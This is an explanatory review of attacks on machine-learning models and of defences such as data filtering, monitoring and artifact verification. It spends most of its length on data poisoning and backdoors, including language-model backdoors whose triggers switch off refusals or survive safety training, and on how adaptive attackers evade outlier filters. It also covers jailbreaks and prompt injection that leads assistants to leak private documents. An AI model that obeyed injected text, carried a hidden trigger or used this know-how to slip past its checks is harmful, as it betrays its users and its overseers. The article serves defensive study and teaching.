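# How well data profiling, multimodal training, behaviour monitoring and supply chain authentication defend AI systems against attack

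## What are the attacks, and what is each defence supposed to do?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than following rules written by a programmer, which opens it to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker who tampers with the examples changes what the model learns. An attacker who can reach only the finished model may still find inputs that it gets wrong, or use its answers to learn something about its training data. Adversarial machine learning is the study of these attacks and the defences against them. Most of the attacks are classed as poisoning, evasion or privacy attacks.

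Four kinds of defence act at different points in a model's life. Data profiling means describing a dataset statistically and removing or flagging what does not fit. Multimodal training means training one model on two or more kinds of data, such as images and text. Behaviour monitoring means watching a deployed model's inputs, internal activity, outputs and users for signs of attack. Supply chain authentication means checking cryptographically who issued a dataset, model or software package and whether it has changed since. These four names are not a standard set, and researchers and official bodies mostly use others.

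Much of the official vocabulary comes from two reference works. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, which classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. *ATLAS* (2020) is a catalogue of attack techniques, countermeasures and case studies that MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, has kept revising since. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), MITRE's guide to securing AI systems, describes the catalogue as based partly on real attacks and partly on demonstrations by security researchers, so an entry does not prove that criminals use the technique.

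### Where each attack enters

Suppose a company wants a model to read road signs from a car's camera. It collects photographs from the web, pays contractors to label them, and downloads a general image model that someone else trained. It then trains that model further on the labelled photographs, a step called fine-tuning. Finally, it installs the fine-tuned model in cars and sells access to it as an online service.

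In a poisoning attack, which happens in the first half of this process, an attacker tampers with training data or model parameters so that the trained model misbehaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, distinguishes developers who train from scratch on outside data, developers who fine-tune an outside model, and developers who hand the whole training run to another firm. The road-sign company fine-tunes, so an attacker could tamper with either its photographs or its starting model. The attacker may not need to break in to reach the photographs. Dataset publishers sometimes issue a list of web addresses instead of the images themselves, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace what they serve.

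Poisoning attacks have different goals. Availability poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning, makes the model worse at everything until it is unusable. Nelson and colleagues demonstrated this in 2008 by training a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, which made the filter start rejecting legitimate mail. Targeted poisoning makes the model fail only on a few chosen inputs. For example, the road-sign model would misread the stop sign at one particular crossing but read every other stop sign correctly.

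A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants by poisoning and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the first such attack, in 2017, Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The model learned to put any image with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Backdoors require more of the attacker than other poisoning does, because someone must tamper with the training and also present the trigger once the model is in use.

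Clean-label poisoning can serve any of these aims, but it restricts the attacker to tampered examples whose labels still look correct. This happens when the attacker supplies the data and somebody else labels it. Malware detection works much like this, since anyone can submit a file to a virus-sharing platform and antivirus tools then label it. MITRE records a 2020 incident in which someone flooded one such platform, VirusTotal, with altered copies of a single ransomware program. Some copies would no longer run but still counted as members of the same ransomware family. Vassilev and colleagues interpret the incident as an attempt to make detectors misclassify that family. Clean-label attacks usually need more poisoned examples than attacks with false labels, but they require the attacker to control less.

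Attackers can also poison a model's parameters directly. If the general image model that the company downloads already contains a backdoor, fine-tuning it on clean photographs may not remove the backdoor. Researchers have built backdoors that persist through fine-tuning, and others that persist through additional safety training. Systems that keep learning after release can also be poisoned then. In 2016, Twitter users took less than a day to teach Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, to be abusive. The other real poisoning cases in NIST's account, Google's spam filter and VirusTotal, also involved systems that kept updating on new data.

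An evasion attack alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong or forbidden output. The attacker needs no access to training. Eykholt and colleagues, for example, stuck black and white stickers on real road signs, and a classifier misread them. Changes to a digital image can be too faint for a person to notice. The attacker treats the task as an optimisation problem. Given an image x with correct label y, a model f and a loss L that measures the model's error, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes L(f(x + δ), y) as large as possible while the size of δ stays below a limit ε. An attacker with access to the model's parameters can calculate in which direction to change each pixel.

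Evasion works differently against language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. In one case, researchers drew a forbidden term in ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that blocked the plain word gave the harmful answer. Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an assistant can mistake text in a web page or email for an instruction. NIST classifies these attacks separately for generative AI, as direct prompting and indirect prompt injection, but they fit the definition of evasion. Injected instructions can also serve purposes other than evasion, such as sending a user's private documents to the attacker.

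Privacy attacks use a model's outputs or parameters to learn about its training data or to copy the model, without changing how the model behaves. In membership inference, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can itself do harm. If the training data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, for example, learning that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease. Because training lowers the model's error on the records it trains on, the simplest method is to measure the error on the record in question and guess that it was in the training data if the error falls below a threshold.

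Data extraction recovers training text or images, for instance when a chatbot completes a prompt with a real person's address. Model extraction copies the model's abilities or parameters, and can also help an attacker prepare an evasion attack. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley trained a model to imitate commercial translation services, using the services' public answers. They then used the copy to devise inputs that made the real Google Translate and Systran sites produce vulgar outputs and drop sentences.

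NIST classifies attacks first by the damage they do rather than the method they use. An attack can break availability (the system stops being usable), integrity (it produces what the attacker wants) or privacy. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth category, misuse, in which the attacker gets round the owner's restrictions, and it lists poisoning under all four.

### What the attacker knows

The same attack can be easy or hard depending on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it and can only send queries and look at the answers. A gray-box attacker is anywhere in between, and might know the architecture but not the parameters.

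Black-box access is the realistic assumption for a model behind an online service, but it gives the owner limited protection. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to find a successful evasion. Attackers can also train a substitute model, develop a white-box attack against it, and try the result on the real target. Such attacks often transfer, apparently because different models learn overlapping boundaries between classes.

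An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. NIST counts that knowledge as part of white-box knowledge. In practice, though, a tester may have every parameter of a model and still run a standard attack that wasn't designed to beat the filter in front of the model.

### What each defence inspects or changes

Data profiling inspects the dataset before training starts. NIST calls this training data sanitization, and MITRE's entry "Sanitize Training Data" recommends repeating the cleaning for models that keep learning. The premise is that poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones. Some methods look for outliers. An older method, which Nelson and colleagues called Reject On Negative Impact, adds each example in turn and discards it if the model's accuracy falls.

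Multimodal training changes the model itself. It is meant to give the model a second kind of data on which to base its decision, so that an attacker must corrupt both. NIST does not list this as a mitigation and describes the resilience of multimodal models against all three families of attack as an open question. The closest entry in MITRE's catalogue, "Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion", recommends combining independent physical sensors, such as a camera with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so that manipulating one does not overly influence the prediction. PromptRiskDB, an independent site that republishes the catalogue, shows the entry under its earlier name, "Use Multi-Modal Sensors".

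Multi-modal sensors and multimodal training are related but different. A car can carry a camera and a lidar that feed two separately trained models, with a simple rule to compare their outputs. This is sensor fusion without multimodal training. A model trained on captioned web images has had multimodal training, but when a user uploads a single picture, there is no second sensor to check it against. The protection from sensor fusion is supposed to come from the independence of the sensors, which fits with MITRE classing it as a cyber security measure and data sanitisation as an AI measure.

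Behaviour monitoring inspects the model while it is in use. MITRE divides it among several entries. "Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection" (formerly "Adversarial Input Detection") covers statistical tests and auxiliary models that screen inputs, as well as searches for query patterns that suggest someone is optimising an attack. "Generative AI Guardrails" covers filters around language models. "AI Telemetry Logging" covers records of inputs, outputs and, for AI agents, each intermediate step and tool call. A monitor may block a request or only alert a person.

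Supply chain authentication checks files and their origin, but does not assess what the data mean. Under MITRE's "Verify AI Artifacts", developers check a file's cryptographic checksum, a short value computed from the file, which changes if anyone alters the file. In NIST's version, the data provider publishes these values and the downloader recomputes them. A digital signature, which MITRE covers under "Code Signing", adds evidence of who issued the file. These checks are needed because, as Kressel and colleagues observe, most organisations acquire large language models from elsewhere and have little or no means of judging the risk of running them.

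Each defence has some conceivable point of action on each family of attack, though several of the cells below are a stretch.

| Defence | Poisoning | Evasion | Privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data profiling | Before training: flag or remove examples that do not fit | In use: supply a baseline of normal data against which to compare inputs | Before training: remove sensitive or repeated records |
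| Multimodal training | During training: let one kind of data contradict tampering in another | In use: force the attacker to fool several inputs consistently | During training: change what the model memorises, and of which kind |
| Behaviour monitoring | After training and in use: look for triggers, odd internal activity or falling accuracy | In use: screen inputs and outputs | In use: spot or slow suspicious series of queries |
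| Supply chain authentication | Before training and before release: reject altered datasets, models and packages | In use: check the origin of documents and tools that a model loads | Before training and before release: reject substituted models or code that would leak data |

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change what a model reveals, stands outside the four.

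### How to tell whether a defence works

The most direct measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. For a backdoor, this is normally the share of inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, excluding inputs that already belong to that class. Ordinary accuracy is not a substitute, because although availability poisoning lowers it, a model with a backdoor may still score well on a clean test set, where no input contains the trigger. A customer who outsources training and checks the delivered model on their own validation data can therefore miss the backdoor.

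Detectors must also be judged by their false positive rate, the share of harmless items they wrongly flag, because a detector that flags everything catches every attack. The useful figure is the detection rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Suppose 1,000 images in a training set of one million are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them at a false positive rate of 5%. It removes 900 poisoned images and 49,950 good ones. The only way to find out whether the remaining 100 poisoned images are enough for the attack to work is to retrain the model and measure the attack success rate. False positives are also a problem in live monitoring, where attacks are so rare that even a false positive rate of 1% can produce far more false alarms than real detections.

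The third figure is how much accuracy the model loses on clean inputs when the defence is on. It matters because a model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Vassilev and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in the leading defences against evasion. Some of these defences also require much more computation for training or verification.

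All three numbers depend on which attacker the test uses. A filter that removes statistical outliers works well against poison that lies far from the normal data. An attacker who knows about the filter adds a constraint to the optimisation problem so that the poisoned examples look ordinary, and the earlier result doesn't show how well the filter will work against those. Some defences block the attacker's usual methods without removing the weakness. Several defences against evasion worked by hiding the gradients, the quantities that show an attacker which way to change an input. Standard attacks failed against these defences but succeeded once researchers substituted an approximate gradient. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting manipulated inputs. Tramèr and colleagues designed an adaptive attack for each defence they examined and defeated thirteen.

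Real attackers often use crude methods. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector was uncertain about and found 100 evasion attempts, which relied on cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. Cinà and colleagues concede that assuming an attacker has full knowledge does not always reflect practice, but they recommend it because it gives a worst-case analysis. A test with a stock attack therefore gives a defender some information about careless opponents. But an attack success rate from an experiment shows only what that attack achieved, and a better attack may do better. Only a certified defence, which comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the result, sets an upper bound on what such attacks can achieve.

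## Can profiling a training set find the poisoned examples?

Ordinary data profiling looks for mistakes, so it catches poisoned examples only when they look like mistakes. A schema check confirms that each record has the expected fields and types. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a negative word count. The developer also compares the number of examples under each label with the number expected, and looks for duplicates. These checks stop an attacker who submits malformed records, sets one feature to a million, uploads the same file ten thousand times or adds far too many examples to one class.

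An attacker can easily get past all of these checks. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks whose poisoned images keep every pixel within the valid range and whose poisoned emails contain a whole, non-negative number of each word. They point out that a defender could throw out repeated examples, but the attacker can then add a little random noise to each copy. Label counts don't help much either. If an attacker adds 3% more examples to a training set split evenly between two classes, and puts them all in one class, that class grows from 50% of the data to 51.5%.

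### Filters designed for attackers

Nelson and colleagues' method, Reject On Negative Impact, drops an email if adding it to the training set makes a spam filter do much worse on messages with known labels. This suits their own attack, which made the SpamBayes filter useless with control of 1% of the training messages, because an email stuffed with ordinary words does measurable harm by itself. But retraining once per example takes a lot of compute for anything larger than a spam filter. The method also misses poison that does no harm on the defender's own test messages, such as a backdoor.

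Most later methods give every example an anomaly score and discard those with the highest scores. The simplest score is the distance from the class centre. If x is an example's list of features, y its label and μ_y the average of all the examples with that label, the score is

s(x, y) = ‖x − μ_y‖

and the defender might remove the 5% of each class with the highest scores. Other filters use a different idea of "far". One measures distance only along the line between the two class centres, on the grounds that other directions matter less to the classifier. One measures the distance to an example's fifth-nearest neighbour. Another trains a model on all the data and removes the examples with the highest loss, that is, those it fits worst. There is also a filter that finds the few directions in which most of the data vary and removes examples that stick out of them.

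A small trigger may barely change an image's distance from anything. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore look for outliers inside the network. The defender first trains a network on the whole untrusted dataset. Then, for one class at a time, the defender records h_j, the values that an intermediate layer produces for example j, and subtracts the class average h̄. The next step is to find v₁, the direction in which these centred values vary most (the top singular vector). The score of example j is its position along that direction, which *SCRUB-FL* (2026) writes as

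s_j = (h_j − h̄)ᵀ v₁

Squaring the score makes the ranking independent of the sign of v₁, which is arbitrary. The defender discards the examples with the highest scores, by default the top 15%, and retrains on the rest. The method relies on all the poisoned examples sharing a trigger, which shifts them in the same direction. When Tran and colleagues added poisoned images to clean ones, the top singular values increased significantly.

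Activation clustering starts from a similar observation. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on photographs of stop signs and labels the images as speed limits. The trained network classifies both these images and real speed-limit signs as speed limits, but for different reasons. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) expect the difference to appear in the last hidden layer. They take that layer's values for all the examples in one class, compress them to a few dimensions, and split them into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

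*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the defender needs a further test. The defender can treat an unusually small group as poison, use the silhouette score to measure how well separated the groups are, or retrain without the suspect group and see which class the new model puts it in.

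### A worked example

A toy spam filter gives each email a single score, such as a count of suspicious words. The training set has 100 legitimate emails, 20 each at scores of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. It also has 100 spam emails, 20 each at 61, 80, 90, 100 and 119. The class averages are 30 and 90. The filter puts its boundary halfway between them, at 60, and classifies every email correctly. The defender knows the two averages from earlier clean data and discards any training email whose score is more than 30 from the average for its label.

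Now an attacker adds ten emails labelled as legitimate. If the attacker crudely gives them a score of 500, the legitimate average rises to 72.7 and the boundary to 81.4, so the 40 spam emails at 61 and 80 get through. The outlier filter easily prevents this because the ten emails are 470 away from the average. Once it removes them, the boundary returns to 60.

A more careful attacker gives the ten emails a score of 60, which is exactly 30 from the average, so the filter removes nothing. The legitimate average rises to 32.7 and the boundary to 61.4, and the 20 spam emails that score 61 get through.

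The careful attack did half the damage of the crude one, and it did that much only because some of the spam was very close to the boundary. A filter that misses every poisoned example can still be worth having, because it also limits the damage. However many emails the attacker adds at 60, the legitimate average stays below 60 and the boundary below 75, so the spam at 80 never gets through.

### An attacker who knows the filter

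Koh and colleagues tested the five distance, neighbour, loss and direction filters described above against attacks designed to beat them. The defender used one filter to remove 5% of each class, then trained a linear classifier on the rest. The attacker could add at most 3% poisoned examples, so every filter removed more data than the attacker had added. An attack counted as successful only if it raised the classifier's error whichever filter the defender chose.

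On the Enron spam dataset, 3% poison raised the error from 3% to 24%. On IMDB film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, it raised the error from 12% to 29%. The error rose less on images of dogs and fish, from 1% to 8%, and barely changed on handwritten ones and sevens.

The attacks combine several techniques. A filter that looks for isolated points fails if the attacker puts the poisoned points close together, because each then has near neighbours. This barely limits the attacker. Koh and colleagues prove that, for two common kinds of linear classifier, copies of just two poisoned points, one per class, can achieve anything that many different points can, provided the region that passes the filter is convex. Against filters based on class centres, which a few points can't move far, they add the filter's threshold as a constraint in the attacker's optimisation problem.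 The careful attacker in the spam example used the same method, but with one feature instead of thousands.

Filters that remove high-loss points are harder to evade, because the model often fits poorly the poison that changes it. Koh and colleagues first choose bad model parameters that make many errors on the test set but still fit the training data fairly well. They then search for poisoned points that steer training towards those parameters and have low loss under them. The resulting model therefore also has low loss on the poison. On the Enron dataset, one version of this attack took 27 seconds on two processor cores to reach an error of 17%.

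These experiments may overstate the threat, because the attacker knew the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure. When Koh and colleagues changed the defender's loss function or optimisation method without telling the attacker, the attacks still beat four of the filters, but the loss filter removed much of the damage. The poisoned emails were lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any sentence a person would write. None of the older published attacks they tried, which were not adapted to the filters, got past them.

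Filtering can be enough for the ones and sevens because the two classes are easy to separate, so a small shift in the boundary misclassifies few examples. Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved that no attack with a low share of poison could do much damage on this dataset if the defender used both filters based on class centres. When Koh and colleagues left out the filter that measures distance along the line between the centres, 1% poison raised the error from 0.7% to 4%.

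### Poison with correct labels

Koh's attacker could choose false labels, but Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that an attacker can poison a malware detector without them. The attacker plants a watermark, a fixed combination of feature values, in harmless programs and submits them to a platform that supplies training data. Antivirus engines provide the training labels and correctly mark these programs as benign, so the classifier learns to associate the watermark with harmless software. The attacker can then release malware with the same watermark to evade detection.

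Severi and colleagues poisoned 6,000 harmless Windows programs, 1% of the training set, by adding a watermark that used only the 17 features they could edit without breaking a program. They tried three ways of choosing the watermark against two classifiers, a decision-tree model and a neural network. The two stronger methods reduced detection of watermarked malware to as little as 41%. The third, called Combined, produced watermarks that blend in better with ordinary software but left detection at about 83% to 85%.

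Even when only the 32 most important features were kept to help the defender, spectral signatures removed just 328 to 962 of the 6,000 poisoned files, along with about 45,000 of the 300,000 benign files (15%). Deleting 15% of the files at random would have removed around 900 poisoned ones, so the method did about as well as chance and in one case much worse.

Severi and colleagues tested a variant of activation clustering that replaces its clustering algorithm with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups. It caught 27% to 64% of the poisoned files but also discarded 31% to 46% of the benign ones. Isolation Forest, a general anomaly detector, did far better against the two stronger watermarks, catching all 6,000 poisoned files and discarding only 4% to 5% of the benign ones. Against the Combined watermark, it caught only about 200 poisoned files.

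*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) did test activation clustering, using the original code, on another clean-label backdoor in malware. The method failed there too, because the hidden-layer activations of the clean and poisoned files were too similar to separate. One likely reason is that the method assumes the attacker has changed labels. A mislabelled stop sign still produces activations like those of other stop signs, so clustering can separate it from the class it was wrongly assigned to. A harmless program with a watermark is correctly labelled, so its activations probably resemble those of the other programs in its class.

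Image classifiers have the same problem. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral signatures defence with the poisoned class already known and the method set to flag 135 images, of which only 100 could be poisoned. In most of the tests the method flagged none of the poisoned images, and in its best test it flagged about half.

### Are some poisoned examples impossible to find?

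*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that the failures so far reflect a more basic difficulty than the lack of a good filter. Statistical methods for removing outliers have guarantees when the defender knows how the clean data is distributed, for instance that it roughly follows a bell curve. Nobody has such a description of natural images. Without one, the paper argues, a trigger is just another feature that helps to predict the label, as whiskers help to predict the label "cat".

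They illustrate this by pasting hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large image dataset. The labels stay correct and a cat in a hat is plausible, yet adding a hat to other images makes the trained model more likely to classify them as cats. They also find triggers that no attacker planted. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated image can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. A detector that removes everything that behaves like a trigger would also remove natural features such as antlers.

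*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found backdoors in models that nobody had poisoned, then tested activation clustering on sets of images with and without the triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with triggers.

It follows that every detector makes some assumption about the attack or the data, and Khaddaj and colleagues identify how each can fail:

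- Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that clean and poisoned examples separate inside the network. An attacker can design poison that does not.
- Some defences assume that the trigger is small. A hat isn't.
- Others, in the spirit of Reject On Negative Impact, assume that poison does not help the model on clean data. Clean-label poison can.
- Certificates from ensembles of models assume that the features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker can poison. Many useful features are rare, so the certificates cover only small attacks.

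Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's expected output on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples contain it. The strength of the feature is then

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example changes the model. To measure this on CIFAR-10, they put a red square on 1% of the images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data, although their practical detector uses a cheaper approximation. The advantage of this assumption is that an attacker can't break it for free. If some natural feature is stronger than the trigger, then that feature would itself make a better trigger, and the attacker has gone to some trouble to plant a weaker one.

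In other words, the trigger is either easy to find or not worth planting. This does not fully remove the problem, because a rare dog breed is also a strong feature under this definition. A few more pictures of the breed quickly improve the model, and a defender who deletes those pictures leaves the model unable to recognise it. An attacker may also prefer a weaker trigger for practical reasons, such as being easier to wear past a camera.

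The argument also applies only to a defender who has nothing but the dataset. A developer may know that cats in hats were rare in last year's data, or that all the new ones came from the same contributor. Either fact would be an assumption in Khaddaj's sense, but a reasonable one.

### Poisoning one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) gives an impossibility result on defending against an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker picks a group of similar examples, such as faces of people of a certain age and ethnicity, and adds more of them with the wrong label. The model then misclassifies real members of the group while working normally for everyone else. In one experiment with a face dataset, 29 poisoned images raised the error on one group by 50 percentage points.

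The proof can be illustrated with a group of 50 training examples labelled A, to which an attacker adds 50 more from the same group labelled B. A learner that decides how to classify each group using only that group's examples now has 50 of each label and cannot tell which are real. In general, if n training examples fall into k groups, an attack of at most n/k examples gives every learner of this kind a probability below one half of returning the model it would have learned from clean data. With 50,000 examples and 100 groups, that is at most 500 poisoned examples. Small groups take even fewer. If the smallest group makes up a fraction α of the distribution, fewer than 2αn poisoned examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−αn/2).

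The theorem covers only learners that make decisions group by group. Earlier work had shown that nearest-neighbour classifiers and some linear models behave this way, but the evidence for neural networks is only suggestive. Jagielski and colleagues' own results fit the theorem imperfectly. Even when they added twice as many poisoned examples as the group had members, no group's accuracy fell to zero, and some groups were hard to attack at all.

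The theorem also assumes that nobody checks any labels. One example from the group with a label the defender can trust is enough to tell A from B. Jagielski and colleagues accept this and suggest a diverse, carefully annotated validation set, though the defender would have to guess which groups to include. So the result is best read as a limit on fully automatic filters, which are the kind people want for large datasets.

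Their tests of existing filters gave mixed results. One filter, TRIM, repeatedly discards the examples with the highest loss, and the experimenters even gave it the number of poisoned examples. For the most damaged group of faces, it fully reversed a 48-point drop in accuracy. For another group, the drop grew from 24 to 26 points. TRIM can make things worse because, once the model has learned from the poison, the real examples are the ones with high loss, so TRIM discards them.

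The table below compares how much poison each filter removed with how much data it discarded in total. A filter that deletes examples at random removes the same share of both.

| Test | Filter | Poison removed | Data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severi and colleagues, all watermarks | Spectral signatures | 5–16% | 15% of benign files |
| Severi and colleagues, all watermarks | HDBSCAN variant | 27–64% | 31–46% of benign files |
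| Severi and colleagues, stronger watermarks | Isolation Forest | 100% | 4–5% of benign files |
| Severi and colleagues, Combined watermark | Isolation Forest | 3% | 3–4% of benign files |
| Jagielski and colleagues, faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% of training set |
| Jagielski and colleagues, faces | Spectral signatures | 45% | 15% of training set |
| Jagielski and colleagues, film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% of training set |
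| Jagielski and colleagues, film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% of training set |

Even the 100% for activation clustering on faces helped little. Losing a quarter of the training set hurt the model so much that the damage to the target group fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 percentage points.

### Strength against visibility

A defender might reply that undetectable attacks are usually weak. Adding more poison does more damage but also makes the attack easier to detect, so a filter at least forces the attacker to choose between more damage and a lower chance of detection.

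For spectral signatures, a short calculation shows why. Suppose that a share ε of a class is poisoned, that the trigger shifts the poisoned examples by a vector Δ inside the network, and that clean and poisoned examples otherwise vary in the same way. The poison then adds

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance in the direction of Δ. The method works when this is large enough to make Δ the direction of greatest variation. At a poisoned share of 10% the multiplier ε(1 − ε) is 0.09, and at 1% it is about 0.01. An attacker who uses a tenth as much poison can therefore shift each example about three times as far and be no easier to find. In line with this, *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that both spectral signatures and activation clustering missed a backdoor when only 0.4% of the training data carried it.

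But the formula also shows a weakness in this reply, because the attacker can reduce Δ instead of ε. In the hidden-trigger test, roughly an eighth of the class was poisoned, yet spectral signatures found no poisoned examples in most cases.

More poison doesn't always help the defender, either. A nearest-neighbour filter catches a single stray point but misses a tight cluster. With enough poison, the attacker can move the class centres that the filter uses. Low shares of poison did nothing on the ones and sevens, but Koh and colleagues report that Steinhardt's team raised the error there by 39 percentage points with 30% poison. Few attackers control that much of a dataset, so the reply is mostly right about attacks that aim to make a model worse at everything. It is less reassuring about backdoors, because Khaddaj and colleagues cite effective backdoor attacks on web-scale datasets that used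 around 100 poisoned examples.

However, even a filter that can be evaded leaves an attacker worse off than no filter, because the attacker must either accept a weaker attack or learn the defender's training procedure to avoid weakening it. Severi's Combined watermark escaped every filter, but more than 80% of the watermarked malware was still detected with no defence in place.

### Detectors from 2026

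Recent work on classifiers mostly looks for signs of poisoning that an attacker can't hide without weakening the attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) states this aim explicitly, noting that adaptive attacks have repeatedly shrunk the differences older filters depend on while remaining just as effective. Khaddaj and colleagues had a similar aim when they made their strongest-feature assumption.

*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) uses the fact that networks usually learn a backdoor more easily than ordinary examples. Poisoned examples therefore tend to have low loss, whereas the loss filter in Koh's experiments looks for high loss. No fixed threshold separates them exactly, because some clean examples have equally low loss. The method instead selects the half of the data with the lowest loss, where the poison is more concentrated, and makes the model unlearn the other half. The defender uses the resulting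 model, which has a very strong backdoor, to identify the poisoned examples, then trains a new model on the rest.

Other detectors rely on a small reference set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. *SCR* (2026) requires this set to be labelled, but assumes no knowledge of the trigger, the target class, the share of poison or whether there is any poison at all. This is a sensible answer to Khaddaj's argument, because the reference set supplies the missing information about what clean data look like. Someone still has to collect and check the reference set, but that is a much smaller job than checking the whole training set.

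Uneven class sizes make detection harder. According to *RPP* (2026), attacks on imbalanced datasets succeed with less poison, while existing detectors become less accurate and produce many more false positives. Many standard test datasets, including CIFAR-10, have classes of equal size, so results on them may overstate how well a detector would work on imbalanced data such as fraud records. *RPP* proposes a detector with a certificate and claims to be the first to certify the identification and removal of poisoned training examples.

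The most encouraging result against an adaptive attack comes from a defence that changes how the model is trained instead of filtering the data. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a way of training in which separate branches of the network learn from the poisoned and the clean examples. The paper tests this defence against poison whose internal features closely resemble those of clean images. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 80.84% to 1.90% and raised accuracy on clean images from 75.58% to 90.03%. The low starting accuracy suggests that the disguise greatly reduced the model's accuracy, which a developer might well have noticed. The paper's suggested explanation for the disguise failing is that it depends on a special training objective, which the defender doesn't use. The test used a small network and an attack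 designed by the same team as the defence. An outside team trying to break the defence might find a disguise that survives ordinary training.

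## Does data profiling still work on the training data of language models?

Most of the filters described so far check a labelled dataset one class at a time. Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses unlabelled text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Without labels, these filters have no class centre from which to measure distance and no false labels to catch. The text comes from millions of web pages by different authors, and a large model's training set runs to trillions of tokens, so people can read only a tiny sample of it.

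Developers filter this text, but mainly for quality. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how well poison in web page comments survives one open pipeline, which produced the Dolma 3 dataset. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies 97% of the documents available to Dolma 3, and found comments on 3.4% of the pages. They then replaced those comments with poison in their own copies, without posting anything on real sites.

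The software that extracts text from a page kept the comments 71.9% of the time. Next came rules about things like length and repetition, which 28.8% of the pages passed. A language filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left, so about 5.5% passed all three. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

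or 0.13%. That sounds tiny, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

The filters removed 94.5% of the poisoned pages, but they also removed 92.8% of pages with their original comments, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates. The filters remove most of the poison because they remove most pages, poisoned or not, and an attacker can make up for that by posting more.

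Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left about two-thirds of the claims meant to change the trained model's beliefs.

### How much poison a model needs

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. This would make large models safer, since the attacker would have to supply a huge amount of text to make up 0.1% of a huge dataset. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Following a common rule for using computing power efficiently, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, from 12 billion tokens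 for the smallest to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times, which resulted in 72 models. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

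The researchers measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, meaning how unpredictable the text is, with and without the trigger. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was clearly degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100 documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

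420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the smallest model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the largest

If the attack needed a constant share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

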